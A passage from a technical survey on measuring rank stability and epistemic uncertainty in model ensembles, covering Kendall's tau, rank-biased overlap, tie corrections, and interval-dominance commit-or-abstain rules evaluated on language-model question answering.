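A tie counts as half. In the example, π(A, B) is 0.6, while π(A, C) and π(B, C) are both 1, so the members disagree only about the order of A and B. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (Hariri, Hinczewski and colleagues, 2026) suggests reporting a similar probability when ranking language models on a benchmark, because near ties make a ranking sensitive to small changes. Interval dominance, covered in the next section, is a stricter criterion that requires one candidate's lowest score to exceed another's highest.

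Order probabilities can mislead when combined into a ranking. Suppose three ensemble members give the orders A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Two of the three put A above B, two put B above C, and two put C above A, so the majority preferences form a cycle. Methods such as Bradley–Terry and PageRank, which a later section covers, can still produce a single order from such comparisons, but that order hides the conflict.

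An item can also have a high order probability against every rival and never rank first. Suppose five ensemble members all put A second, each with a different rival in first place. A ranks above each of these rivals in four of the five members, but its share of first choices is zero. Measuring how often A would be the answer therefore requires counting first choices directly.

### The whole ranking

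Kendall's tau compares two complete rankings. It considers every pair of candidates and counts the pair as concordant if both rankings put it in the same order and discordant if they do not:

τ = (concordant pairs − discordant pairs) / (n(n − 1)/2)

Identical rankings have a tau of 1, reversed rankings have −1, and unrelated rankings average 0. The orders A, B, C and B, A, C agree on two pairs of items and disagree on one, so their tau is 1/3. Five members form ten pairs. Four pairs have identical rankings and six have a tau of 1/3, so the mean pairwise tau is (4 × 1 + 6 × 1/3)/10 = 0.6. The top-1 agreement is also 0.6, but only by coincidence.

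Mean pairwise tau averages over candidate pairs as well as over members. Two independently drawn members put candidates a and b in opposite orders with probability 2π(1 − π), where π is the order probability of a over b. The expected tau between the members is therefore the average of (2π − 1)² over all candidate pairs. Every pair has the same weight, whether it consists of the two best candidates or the two worst.

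Spearman's correlation measures how far candidates move. If dᵢ is the difference between candidate i's positions in two rankings,

ρ = 1 − 6 Σᵢ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

Spearman's correlation squares the differences in rank, so one long move counts for more than several short ones. With ten candidates, moving one candidate by five places reverses five pairs, and so does swapping five separate pairs of neighbours. Tau is 0.78 in both cases, but Spearman's correlation is 0.82 for the long move and 0.94 for the swaps. Spearman's correlation is useful when a large move would be a warning, and misleading when the candidate that moves is irrelevant to the decision. In the worked example, its mean over all pairs of members is 0.7.

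Kendall's W summarises all the members at once. Add up the positions that each candidate receives, and let S be the sum of the squared differences between these totals and their mean. Then

W = 12S / (M²(n³ − n))

A receives positions 1, 1, 2, 1 and 2, a total of 7. B has a total of 8 and C has 15. The mean total is 10, so S = 9 + 4 + 25 = 38 and W = 0.76. A value of 1 means that all members give the same order. *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (2026) uses W to measure whether rankings of uncertainty methods hold under different experimental conditions. When the methods were ranked by the quality of their epistemic estimates, W was at least 0.81 for every factor varied.

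W is hard to interpret without knowing the number of members. It is tied to the mean Spearman correlation ρ̄ by

ρ̄ = (MW − 1) / (M − 1)

Members that rank at random have an expected correlation of zero, so their expected W is 1/M. That is 0.2 for five members and 0.5 for two, which could look like moderate agreement. W is zero when half the members give one order and half give the exact reverse, even though the members within each half agree completely. Vote entropy would be 1 bit in this case, which shows that only two candidates receive first-place votes.

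### The top of the list

Measures of the whole ranking are less useful when most candidates are poor. A language model may have tens of thousands of possible next tokens, of which only a few make sense. *Pattern-Based Graph Classification* (2025) raises this objection to tau because its task is to select only the best-ranked patterns, so disagreement at the bottom matters less.

The effect can be large even with 20 candidates. In the first case, two ensemble members agree on the top two candidates but rank the other 18 in random order. In the second, they swap the top two and agree on the rest. The table gives averages for the first case because its rankings are random.

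| | Same top two, random tail | Top two swapped, same tail |
|---|---|---|
| Kendall's tau | 0.19 | 0.99 |
| Spearman's correlation | 0.27 | 1.00 |
| Rank-biased overlap, p = 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Same first choice? | Yes | No |

In 153 of the 190 pairs of candidates, both candidates are in the tail, so Kendall's tau mostly reflects random reordering there. A researcher who relied on tau would flag the case with the stable answer as uncertain and miss the case where the answer changes.

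One remedy is to compare only the top k candidates. The top-k overlap, Aₖ, is the number of candidates that appear in the top k of both members' rankings, divided by k. In the worked example, every member has A and B in its top two, so A₂ is 1 for every pair of members, and a system that returns two answers would return the same two whichever member it used.

Top-k overlap changes when a candidate falls from position k to k + 1, but not when one falls from k + 1 to last place. It also ignores order within the top k. Average overlap, which *Finding Influential Bloggers* (2015) defines as the mean of the top-1, top-2 and so on up to top-n overlaps, depends less on a single cutoff. For the orders A, B, C and B, A, C, it is (0 + 1 + 1)/3, or 0.67.

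Rank-biased overlap gives more weight to the top:

RBO = (1 − p) Σ_d pᵈ⁻¹ A_d

Here d is the depth, starting from 1, and p is a number between 0 and 1. The first three depths carry 87.5% of the weight at p = 0.5 but only 27% at p = 0.9. The choice of p therefore determines which positions matter, and results with different values of p are not comparable.

Webber, Moffat and Zobel (2010), in *A similarity measure for indefinite rankings*, introduced rank-biased overlap for lists that may be incomplete or share only some items, such as the results of two search engines. Next-token rankings raise the same problem when an experimenter sees only each ensemble member's 20 most probable tokens, because those lists may contain different tokens. Kendall's tau can't be applied directly to such lists because it requires both rankings to cover the same candidates.

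The formula needs an adjustment for short lists. If the sum stops after n candidates, two identical rankings score 1 − pⁿ, which is only 0.39 for three candidates at p = 0.85. Dividing the sum by 1 − pⁿ restores a maximum of 1. With this correction, the rankings ABC and BAC have a rank-biased overlap of 0.43 at p = 0.5 and 0.63 at p = 0.9.

### Ties

All of these measures need a rule for ties, which are common when members score items out of ten or software rounds probabilities. If all five members of an ensemble give A and B the same top score and the program always lists A first, top-1 agreement is 1.0 even though no member scored A above B.

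*The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap* (Corsi and Urbano, 2024) examined search rankings submitted from 2009 to 2014 to the Web track of TREC, an evaluation of search systems. On average, 26% of the documents were tied. Breaking ties by document identifier inflated the similarity scores because it put tied documents in the same order in both rankings. Breaking them at random removed this bias but added noise.

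They instead average the agreement over every way of breaking the ties. If three candidates tie for positions 4 to 6, each is in the top five in two thirds of them and counts as two thirds of a candidate at depth five. They recommend this version when one of the rankings is a reference. For two rankings of equal standing, such as those from two ensemble members, they develop another version that corrects for the information lost through ties.

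Kendall's tau has a similar correction, called tau-b. If N is the number of candidate pairs and T₁ and T₂ are the numbers of tied pairs in the two rankings,

τ_b = (concordant − discordant) / √((N − T₁)(N − T₂))

It equals ordinary tau when there are no ties.

### Disagreement about order and about probability

Now consider five members whose order never changes:

| Member | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
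| 1 | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.15 |

All five members rank A first, but member 1 assigns it a 5% chance of being wrong and member 5 assigns it 45%. The mutual information is about 0.068 nats (a nat is the natural-logarithm unit of entropy, about 1.44 bits), compared with only about 0.011 nats in the first ensemble, where the order did change.

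The same reversal occurs with the pairwise measure of Schweighofer and colleagues, the expected KL divergence between two randomly drawn members, because it also measures differences between probabilities. It is about 0.021 nats for the first ensemble and 0.150 nats for the second. The pairwise measure is never smaller than mutual information, and in their tests it usually separated familiar from unfamiliar images better.

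Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, connect the two kinds of disagreement. They define epistemic uncertainty as the average reduction in loss from learning which member's probabilities are right. If the loss is the negative log-probability of the correct answer, the result is mutual information. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a correct one, it is

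average over members of [maxᶜ pₘ(c) − pₘ(c\*)]

where pₘ(c) is the probability that member m gives candidate c, and c\* is the first choice of the average prediction. This is zero when every member's first choice is c\*. In the first ensemble c\* is A, and only members 3 and 5 contribute, with 0.02 each. The average is 0.008.

| Measure | First ensemble | Second ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Top-1 agreement | 0.60 | 1.00 |
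| Variation ratio, from votes | 0.40 | 0 |
| Variation ratio, from average probabilities | 0.54 | 0.23 |
| Vote entropy (bits) | 0.97 | 0 |
| Mean pairwise tau | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Mean Spearman correlation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Kendall's W | 0.76 | 1.00 |
| Mutual information (nats) | 0.011 | 0.068 |
| Expected loss of accuracy from not knowing the right member | 0.008 | 0 |

The members of the first ensemble disagree about which answer is best, but the last row shows that choosing A instead of B lowers the chance of a correct answer by only two percentage points if the probabilities from member 3 or member 5 are correct. Low top-1 agreement can therefore mean that the choice hardly matters. The disagreement would matter more if each member gave its top answer a probability of 0.95.

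The candidate with the highest average probability can also differ from the one that wins the majority vote. If two members each give A and B probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49, while a third gives them 0.10 and 0.90, A wins the vote but B has the higher average probability, 0.63. Anyone reporting top-1 agreement should state which answer the system would return.

Hofman and colleagues tested which measure is most useful for each task. In active learning, where the system chooses which examples a person should label, choosing with the measure based on right and wrong answers required the fewest labels on several image datasets. This makes sense because a new label is most useful where it could change the predicted class. Mutual information was better for recognising unfamiliar images. With an ensemble trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, mutual information detected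 images from another dataset, CIFAR-100, with an AUROC of 0.860, compared with 0.762 for the measure based on right and wrong answers. An unfamiliar image may make the members' confidence diverge while their top-ranked class stays the same.

Hofman and colleagues argue that neither measure of epistemic uncertainty is the right criterion for selective prediction, because the system should refuse the questions with the highest expected loss, which includes aleatoric uncertainty. When the evaluator counts errors, the criterion is one minus the highest average probability, which *Deep Bayesian Active Learning with Image Data* calls the variation ratio. They add that this works only as well as the members represent the true uncertainty. Rank stability can still help explain why a question is risky, since it separates epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty.

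### Order probability from Gaussian scores

Counting members is a coarse way to estimate an order probability, because five members without ties allow only the values 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. If the scores are roughly Gaussian, as in Laplace-LoRA, a formula gives the probability directly. Let the scores of a and b have means μa and μb, variances σa² and σb², and covariance cov. The margin is the difference between the scores:

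Δ = sa − sb

If the two scores are jointly Gaussian, the margin is Gaussian too. Its mean is μa − μb and its variance is

σΔ² = σa² + σb² − 2cov

Candidate a ranks above b when Δ is greater than zero. Subtracting the mean of Δ and dividing by its standard deviation turns it into a standard normal variable, so

π(a, b) = P(Δ > 0) = Φ((μa − μb) / σΔ)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than x. In the earlier Edinburgh and Glasgow example, with a mean margin of 0.5 and unit variances, the order probability is Φ(0.354), or about 0.64, at a correlation of 0 and Φ(1.118), or about 0.87, at a correlation of 0.9.

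The covariance matters because much of the variation may be common to both scores. If sa = u + ea and sb = u + eb, where u is a shift common to both, the margin is ea − eb, which does not depend on u. In the example with correlation 0.9, u could account for 0.9 of each score's variance of 1, leaving only 0.1 that can affect the order. Separate error bars on the two scores can therefore overlap widely even when the order is nearly certain. A shift common to all candidates also leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged.

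The formula can also use the size of each member's preference, which a count discards. Let the margin be the natural logarithm of A's probability divided by B's. In the first ensemble, the five margins are 0.51, 0.25, −0.05, 0.79 and −0.05, with a mean of 0.29 and a standard deviation of 0.36. This gives an order probability of about 0.79 instead of 0.6, because the members that rank A first favor it by much larger margins than the others favor B. In the second ensemble, the same calculation gives 0.95 instead of 1. No member ranks B first, but the margins vary enough that a Gaussian fitted to them implies B would come first in about one in twenty further members.

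These estimates can be inaccurate when the Gaussian assumption fails. Suppose 60% of members have a margin of 1 and 40% have a margin of −0.2. The true order probability is 0.6, but a Gaussian with the same mean and variance gives 0.81. Deep ensembles are especially likely to produce margins clustered like this because their members may reach different solutions, so it is safer to inspect the margins before relying on the formula.

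Even when the assumption holds, the order probability has two limits. If the mean margin is zero, it equals 0.5 whether the standard deviation is 0.01 or 10, so it does not distinguish a well-established tie from complete ignorance. It also compares only two candidates. With three or more, the probability that a is first depends on all the scores and their covariances, and is usually easiest to estimate by drawing many sets of scores.

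### The error from using few members

Unanimity among a few members is weaker evidence than it looks. Let q be the share of all the models a method could produce that would reject a given answer. If the members are independent draws, the probability that M of them all accept it is (1 − q)ᴹ. The 95% upper bound on q is the value that makes this probability 5%:

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/M)

| Members, all in agreement | 95% upper bound on the rate of dissent |
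|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 299 | 1% |

When all M members rank two items in the same order, the 95% upper bound on the share of such models that would reverse it is close to 3/M for larger M. For five members, the usual size of a deep ensemble, the bound is almost one half. When the members are split, the estimate is also imprecise. If three of five members rank A above B, an exact 95% interval for the probability of that order runs from about 0.15 to 0.95.

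Small samples also bias some measures towards agreement. Suppose two candidates are each the first choice of half of all possible members. True top-1 agreement is 0.5, but in a sample of five members the winner gets at least three votes, so measured agreement averages 0.69. Vote entropy averages 0.83 bits instead of 1. Mean pairwise tau does not have this bias, because it averages over pairs of different members without first picking a winner. Values of top-1 agreement, vote entropy and W are therefore not directly comparable between studies that use different numbers of members.

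The bound assumes that the members are independent, which many methods do not ensure. Textual Bayes, for example, can sample prompts that repeat or resemble one another. If thirty members consist of ten groups of three near-copies, the bound is 26%, not 10%. The bound also covers only how often models of the kind sampled would disagree, not how likely the answer is to be wrong, since all of those models may share the same error.

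Some methods, such as Laplace-LoRA, can produce more draws with little extra compute. *A Deeper Look into Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Valdenegro-Toro and Saromo Mori, 2022) studied a related calculation, which draws scores from a Gaussian, applies softmax to each draw and averages the results. It compared small samples with 100,000 draws and found that at least 100 were necessary to avoid choosing the wrong class through sampling error alone. The number needed in other cases depends on the margin. Extra draws cannot correct a poor Gaussian approximation.

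Some direct evidence shows how quickly rankings settle, though it concerns rankings of things other than candidate answers. In *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Genomics Applications*, Saran, Ghanbari and Ohler (2026) ranked RNA sequences by the uncertainty of a model that predicts which proteins bind to them. The ranking from five members of a ten-member ensemble had a tau of 0.90 with the ranking from all ten. For dropout, the tau with the ranking from 100 passes was 0.78 after five passes and 0.91 after 50. The comparison favours the ensemble because its five members made up half of the reference set, while the five dropout passes made up a twentieth of theirs.

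Hariri and colleagues ranked 20 language models on four mathematics competitions of 30 questions each, using 80 answers from each model to each question. They then repeated the ranking with a single answer per question. Even with the best ranking method for each competition, the single-answer rankings had an average tau-b of 0.78 to 0.86 against the ranking by accuracy over all 80 answers. Without ties, a tau of 0.78 means that the two rankings order 11% of model pairs differently.

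On the four competitions combined, the most stable method was not the most accurate. One version of Nanson's rule, a voting method that eliminates candidates in rounds, had the highest agreement with its own 80-answer ranking, with a tau-b of 0.89. Its agreement with the accuracy ranking was only 0.81, while 21 other methods reached 0.87.

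## From unstable rankings to a decision: commit, list alternatives or abstain

A measure of rank stability does not determine what a system should return to its user. The system can give one answer, list several, or abstain, which means giving none. The usual way to get one answer from an ensemble is to average the members' probabilities and return the candidate with the highest average. This can produce a first choice that no member shares:

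| | A | B | C | First choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0 | A |
| Member 2 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.55 | C |
| Average | 0.275 | 0.45 | 0.275 | B |

The two members rank the candidates in exactly opposite orders, yet their average puts B well ahead. B may still be a reasonable choice. If one member has the right probabilities and nobody knows which, B has a 45% chance of being correct in either case, while A and C each have an average chance of 27.5%. But the average doesn't show that the members disagree, since two members that both predicted (0.275, 0.45, 0.275) would produce the same average. It also doesn't show how much the choice depends on the weights. A would come first if member 1 had more than about 82% of the weight.

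On the same example, a majority vote ends in a tie between A and C, and B gets no votes. *The Relative Performance of Ensemble Methods with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) notes that voting is less sensitive than averaging to a single network's output, though it has the same weaknesses as top-1 agreement.

Voting can also include a rule for abstaining. In *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021) return the most common label only if a two-sided binomial test shows that its lead over the runner-up would be unlikely by chance. At the 5% level, ten members that choose between two labels must split at least 9 to 1, and twenty must split at least 15 to 5. Five members cannot pass, because even a 5–0 vote has a p-value of 0.0625.

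On seven datasets, single networks trained from different random starts gave conflicting labels for 4% to 57% of test cases. No two selective ensembles of ten or more members gave conflicting labels. With twenty members, the ensembles abstained on 16.5% of cases in a small German credit dataset and on less than 4% in the other six. The test limits the chance of returning a label other than the one most such networks would choose, but that majority label may itself be wrong.

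### Interval dominance

A system can also list every candidate that the members leave open. Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin (2026), in *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty*, do this with an ensemble of LoRA adapters. They replace the average with a credal set, which here contains every possible weighted average of the adapters' predictions. The method has five steps:

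1. Fine-tune five adapters on the same frozen model with deliberately different settings. The adapters modify different weight matrices, have ranks from 4 to 16 and learning rates from 0.0001 to 0.0005, and train on different random resamples of the data.
2. Run all five on the question and record the probability that each gives to each candidate.
3. Find each candidate's lowest and highest probability across the adapters.
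4. Eliminate candidate a if some candidate b has a lowest probability above a's highest.
5. If one candidate remains, commit to it, with its lowest probability as the confidence. Otherwise, list the remaining candidates.

The test in step 4 is called interval dominance. It guarantees that b ranks above a however the adapters are weighted. Let the weights λₘ be non-negative and add up to one, and let q(c) = Σₘ λₘpₘ(c) be the weighted average for candidate c. A weighted average cannot be lower than the lowest value or higher than the highest, so

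q(b) ≥ lowest p(b) > highest p(a) ≥ q(a)

This holds for equal weights, for weights learned from data and for a single adapter with all the weight.

For the two five-member ensembles in the previous section, the ranges are:

| Candidate | First ensemble | Second ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.38–0.55 | 0.55–0.95 |
| B | 0.25–0.42 | 0.04–0.30 |
| C | 0.18–0.22 | 0.01–0.15 |

In the first ensemble, A's lowest probability of 0.38 is above C's highest but below B's highest, so the rule returns {A, B}. In the second, A's lowest probability of 0.55 is above the highest for either B or C, so the rule commits to A with a confidence of 0.55, even though this ensemble has the higher mutual information. However, the rule doesn't account for how much the choice matters. In the first ensemble, the choice between A and B hardly matters, so the longer answer may not be worth the user's time.

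The rule can return a list even when the ranking is stable. Suppose two ensemble members give candidates A, B and C probabilities of (0.50, 0.40, 0.10) and (0.38, 0.32, 0.30). Both rank them A, B, C, so every measure of order shows perfect agreement. But the rule returns {A, B} because A's lowest probability, 0.38, is below B's highest, 0.40, even though those two values come from different members. Separate error bars on two correlated scores mislead in the same way.

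### Maximality and E-admissibility

Two other rules need less evidence to eliminate a candidate. Maximality eliminates candidate a if some candidate b has a higher probability than a under every member. In the last example, it eliminates B and commits to A.

E-admissibility keeps a candidate only if it comes first under at least one weighting of the members. Suppose two members give candidates A, B and C probabilities of (0.70, 0.30, 0) and (0, 0.30, 0.70). Maximality keeps B because neither A nor C beats it under both members. E-admissibility returns only {A, C}, because A and C always share a probability of 0.70, so under any weighting one of them has at least 0.35 and beats B's 0.30. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues illustrate the difference with three bets in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*. Two have expected values that move in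 opposite directions between 0.25 and 0.75 as the probability changes, and the third is always worth 0.40. The third is never the best, but neither of the others beats it under every probability.

In the averaging example at the start of this section, E-admissibility keeps B because B comes first when the two members have similar weights. All three rules return {A, B, C} there.

In *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, Troffaes (2018) proves that maximality keeps every option that E-admissibility keeps, and that interval dominance keeps every option that maximality keeps. In an example with six bets on a coin whose probability of heads is between 28% and 70%, E-admissibility keeps three bets, maximality four and interval dominance five.

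Troffaes calls the set from interval dominance "arguably too large" but notes that it takes less computation. For n options, interval dominance needs 2n bounds, while maximality needs n² − n. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, that is 200,000 bounds against about 10 billion, but with a four-option question it is only 8 against 12. Maximality would therefore add almost no computation on multiple-choice questions, and it could shorten some of the lists.

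### Tokens and meanings

Manchingal and colleagues apply interval dominance at two levels. At the token level, every token in the vocabulary is a candidate for the first position of the answer. This takes one forward pass per adapter and suits multiple-choice questions, where the first token is the option letter.

For written answers, token rankings mix differences in wording with differences in content. In one example, a passage about Diwali ends by mentioning special holiday meals, and the question asks what people make for the event. Three adapters rank "special" highest as the first token, and two rank "Special" highest. The probability of "special" ranges from 0.029 to 0.938 across the adapters, and four tokens survive, although the adapters agree on the answer.

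The meaning level avoids this problem:

1. The adapters extend partial answers one token at a time. The search drops a partial answer when its highest probability under any adapter falls below the lowest probability of some completed answer. This is safe because a continuation is never more probable than the text it continues. The search keeps at most eight partial answers at once and stops at 32 tokens.
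2. Each adapter judges whether two completed answers mean the same thing. They join the same semantic cluster only if all five adapters consider "yes" at least as probable as "no".
3. Each adapter's probability for a meaning is the sum of its probabilities for the wordings in that cluster.
4. The probability that an adapter gives to answers the search never wrote out is its unexplored mass. Because any of those answers might belong to any meaning, this mass raises the upper bound of every meaning.
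5. The system commits if one meaning survives interval dominance and its lowest probability is at least as high as the largest unexplored mass. Otherwise an unwritten answer might still be better.

In the Diwali example, the search finds five differently worded answers, which form one cluster. The cluster's probability ranges from 0.776 to 0.872, and the unexplored mass is at most 0.224. The system commits with a confidence of 0.776, and the answer is correct.

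### Results on multiple-choice questions

The experiments used three open models: Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B. The two multiple-choice tests had 500 questions each. OpenBookQA has elementary science questions with a supporting fact, and ARC-Challenge has harder science questions. The adapters trained on OpenBookQA were also tested on ARC-Challenge to see how they handled unfamiliar questions. For comparison, the fifth column gives the accuracy of the same five adapters when averaged and used to answer the same share of questions, lowest entropy first.

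| Test | Model | Committed | Accuracy when committed | Accuracy of the averaged adapters | Correct option in the returned set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | Llama | 83.0% | 97.1% | 95.9% | 96.6% |
| OpenBookQA | Gemma | 86.4% | 98.4% | 98.6% | 98.4% |
| OpenBookQA | Qwen | 90.6% | 95.4% | 95.4% | 95.6% |
| ARC-Challenge | Llama | 73.4% | 90.5% | 88.8% | 88.8% |
| ARC-Challenge | Gemma | 88.2% | 93.4% | 92.7% | 93.0% |
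| ARC-Challenge | Qwen | 89.2% | 91.7% | 90.8% | 91.2% |

The system committed to a single answer on 73–91% of questions. Manchingal and colleagues summarise the accuracy of these answers as 89–98%, though the lowest figure in their detailed results is 90.5%. The advantage over averaging is at most 1.7 points, so most of the accuracy comes from the ensemble. The lists were short, averaging 1.14 to 1.50 tokens per question with single answers included, but some omitted the correct option. Judging by the figures for ARC-Challenge with Llama, about one in six lists with more than one token did so.

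In a second experiment, the researchers replaced or altered the supporting fact in 500 OpenBookQA questions. The commitment rate fell from 87–92% to 65–71%, and the average set grew from 1.12–1.24 to 1.77–2.21 tokens. The remaining commitments were still 89–96% accurate, so many of these questions were evidently answerable without the original fact.

Manchingal and colleagues also checked whether the intervals were realistic. They grouped questions by the midpoint of the chosen answer's interval and compared each group's accuracy with its average interval. Accuracy fell inside the average interval in 24 of the 30 groups. In the other six it was below the lower bound, which means the adapters were jointly overconfident. A match on average does not show that the interval is right for each question. *A calibration test for evaluating set-based epistemic uncertainty representations* (2025) treats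 calibration as a necessary condition for a credal set to contain the true distribution, so passing the test does not prove that the set contains it.

### Results on written answers

The written tests were CoQA, which has conversational questions about a passage, and TriviaQA, which has trivia questions with or without a passage. Each setting had 250 questions. The table gives the range across the three models.

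| Setting | Committed | Accuracy when committed | Accuracy of the top answer on all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | 31–48% | 91–96% | 74–78% |
| CoQA, corrupted passage | 4–8% | 22–33% | 12–14% |
| TriviaQA, no passage | 24–46% | 95–96% | 56–77% |
| TriviaQA, with passage | 1–6% | 94–100% | 76–86% |
| TriviaQA, corrupted passage | 0–1% | 100% (two answers) | 56–67% |

With the wrong CoQA passage, the system rarely committed, and most of its few commitments were wrong. Commitment fell mainly because of the unexplored mass, since the adapters spread their probability over many answers that the search never generated. When the researchers excluded this mass on the original CoQA questions, commitment rose from 31–48% to 38–66%, and accuracy fell from 91–96% to 88–91%.

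The researchers compared the method with others by measuring accuracy at 80% coverage using each method's uncertainty score. The figures are percentages for Llama, Gemma and Qwen, in that order.

| Method | CoQA | TriviaQA, with passage | TriviaQA, no passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best score from the original model | 77.5 / 79.5 / 77.0 | 90.5 / 72.5 / 79.0 | 81.0 / 75.5 / 62.0 |
| Laplace-LoRA, better of two versions | 75.0 / 83.5 / 77.0 | 89.0 / 90.0 / 84.5 | 78.5 / 75.5 / 55.5 |
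| Averaged adapters, entropy | 84.0 / 84.5 / 74.3 | 94.0 / 92.0 / 90.5 | 85.0 / 83.5 / 66.0 |
| Lowest probability across adapters | 84.5 / 85.0 / 82.5 | 92.0 / 91.5 / 86.0 | 86.5 / 84.5 / 62.0 |

The first row includes entropy over semantic clusters. The original model was not fine-tuned on the task and gave different answers, so the row's large deficit on TriviaQA with Gemma does not show that this entropy is a poor signal. The averaged adapters are the fairest comparison, since both methods score the same answers from the same five adapters. On CoQA, the half-point advantage with Llama and Gemma is one more correct answer out of 200. The advantage is larger with Qwen, but averaging is better for all three models on TriviaQA with a passage.

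With Gemma, the lowest probability separated right answers from wrong ones somewhat better. Its AUROC on CoQA was 0.844, compared with 0.806 for the entropy of the average and 0.723 for mutual information. The sets contained almost exactly the answers that the average ranked highest, so the rule mainly contributes the number of answers to show for each question.

Commitment also does not mean that a request is safe. The system committed to a refusal on 97% of 250 harmful requests with Gemma, 72% with Llama and 33% with Qwen. On harmless requests, it committed on 38%, 30% and 23%, respectively. The system commits to a refusal when the adapters agree on it, as with any other answer. The adapters also agree on errors that come from their shared base model, and the system then commits to the wrong answer.

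Working at the level of meaning is slow. Searching for answers took 7–12 seconds per question on CoQA and comparing their meanings took another 5–12 seconds, while sampling 16 answers from one model took 2–3 seconds.

### Whether the rule needs a threshold

The formula has no threshold, which Manchingal and colleagues present as an advantage because nobody has to tune a cutoff for each task. However, the number of members affects how often the system commits, as a threshold would. A new member can only lower a candidate's lowest probability or raise its highest, so for a fixed list of candidates, the set of survivors can only stay the same or grow.

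With two candidates, the probabilities add up to one, so A eliminates B only if A's lowest probability is above 0.5, which means that every member ranks A first. Suppose that 5% of the models a method could produce would rank B first. If the members are independent, all M of them rank A first with probability 0.95ᴹ. The table compares this with the vote test of Black and colleagues at the 5% level.

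| Members | Interval dominance commits to A | Vote test returns A |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 0% |
| 10 | 60% | 91% |
| 20 | 36% | over 99% |
| 100 | 0.6% | over 99% |

Adding members makes the vote test more decisive because they better estimate the most common choice. Interval dominance commits less often as members are added, because it depends on the most extreme members and a larger sample contains more extreme ones. In the example, a method such as Laplace-LoRA, which can draw thousands of members with little compute, would almost never commit under interval dominance.

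In the experiments, token-level commitment also fell as adapters were added. On 500 CoQA development questions, commitment with Llama was 38.6% with two adapters, 31.4% with three, 28.2% with four and 26.6% with five. Meaning-level commitment does not have to fall, because a new adapter also changes which answers the search finds and how they are grouped. With Gemma, it rose from 44.8% with two adapters to 53.8% with three, then fell to 48.8% with five. Manchingal and colleagues describe the results as levelling off at four adapters, but they tested no more than five.

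The rule's answer also depends on which members are in the ensemble. Adding one member that predicts (0.30, 0.45, 0.25) to the second five-member ensemble changes the answer from A to {A, B}, although the average still gives A a probability of 0.69. A single member had a similar effect on TriviaQA with a passage, where one adapter wrote answers in lower case while the others capitalised them. Token-level commitment was at most 2.4% and meaning-level commitment was 1–6%, although the top answer was correct on 76–86% of questions. The researchers did not train ensembles whose members differed only in random seed or only in data resampling, so the effect of deliberately varying the settings is unknown.

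Other credal methods make this choice explicit. *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration* (2026) sets a plausibility threshold, α, on how well a model fits the training data relative to the best-fitting model. Raising α admits fewer models and narrows the intervals. The software library *probly* (2026) includes a method that can discard a chosen fraction of members, starting with those furthest from the average, though its experiments discard none. In *Credal Prediction based on Relative Likelihood* (2025), which also uses α, the trade-off between narrow intervals and containing the true distribution changed little beyond about 20 members. That result comes from one dataset with three classes and does not imply that an ensemble without the threshold would settle at the same size.

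At the meaning level, the rule is also close to a simple cutoff of 0.5. If the search finds only one meaning, the unexplored mass is one minus that meaning's probability. The condition in the last step then requires the lowest probability to be at least one minus itself, which means at least 0.5. With several meanings, the system can commit below 0.5 if the remaining probability is sufficiently divided, but the rule and the simple cutoff gave different decisions only nine times on 2,250 questions.

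This cutoff has a natural interpretation in terms of costs. Suppose that a correct answer is worth 1, a wrong one costs κ and abstaining is worth 0. If L is the answer's lowest probability, its expected value in the worst case is L − κ(1 − L), which is at least zero when

L ≥ κ / (1 + κ)

A cutoff of 0.5 corresponds to κ = 1, where the penalty for a wrong answer equals the reward for a correct one. A medical adviser would normally set κ higher. On CoQA with Llama, the system answered 54% of questions with 93% accuracy at κ = 0.5, 40% with 95% accuracy at κ = 1, and 16% with no errors at κ = 4.

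## Classification: when the samples change the chosen label

A classifier avoids the complications that written answers caused in the last section. It chooses from a fixed set of labels, every member scores all of them in one forward pass, and each test input normally has one correct label. If two members rank different labels first, at least one is wrong, so it is easy to check whether changes in the ranking reveal errors.

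### What makes a label change

Members choose different labels when the margin between the top two is small compared with its spread across members. A simple model shows how the training data affect this ratio. Suppose there are two labels, A and B, and one input feature, x. Each member computes the margin of A over B as a + bx. The training examples are centred on x = 0. Across members, a averages 0 and b averages 1, each with standard deviation s and independently of the other. The margin then has a mean of x and a standard deviation of s√(1 + x²). If it is Gaussian, the probability that a member chooses A is

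Φ(x / (s√(1 + x²)))

Four times as much training data roughly halves s, which gives these probabilities:

| Input | s = 0.5 | s = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| x = 0 (on the average boundary) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| x = 0.1 | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| x = 2 | 0.96 | over 0.999 |
| x = 10 | 0.98 | over 0.999 |

More data makes the label stable except in a narrowing band around the boundary. Moving away from the data does not necessarily make the label less stable, because the margin grows along with its spread. At x = 10, where the members have seen no examples, the label is at least as stable as at x = 2. ReLU networks, whose units output zero for negative inputs, are also linear far from their training data. Toure and Stephens (2026) warn in *Not Just How Much, But Where* that uncertainty scores from such classifiers can be overconfident on unfamiliar inputs.

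Near the decision boundary, two different situations can produce the same average prediction. The table shows the probability that each of five ensemble members assigns to label A for two inputs.

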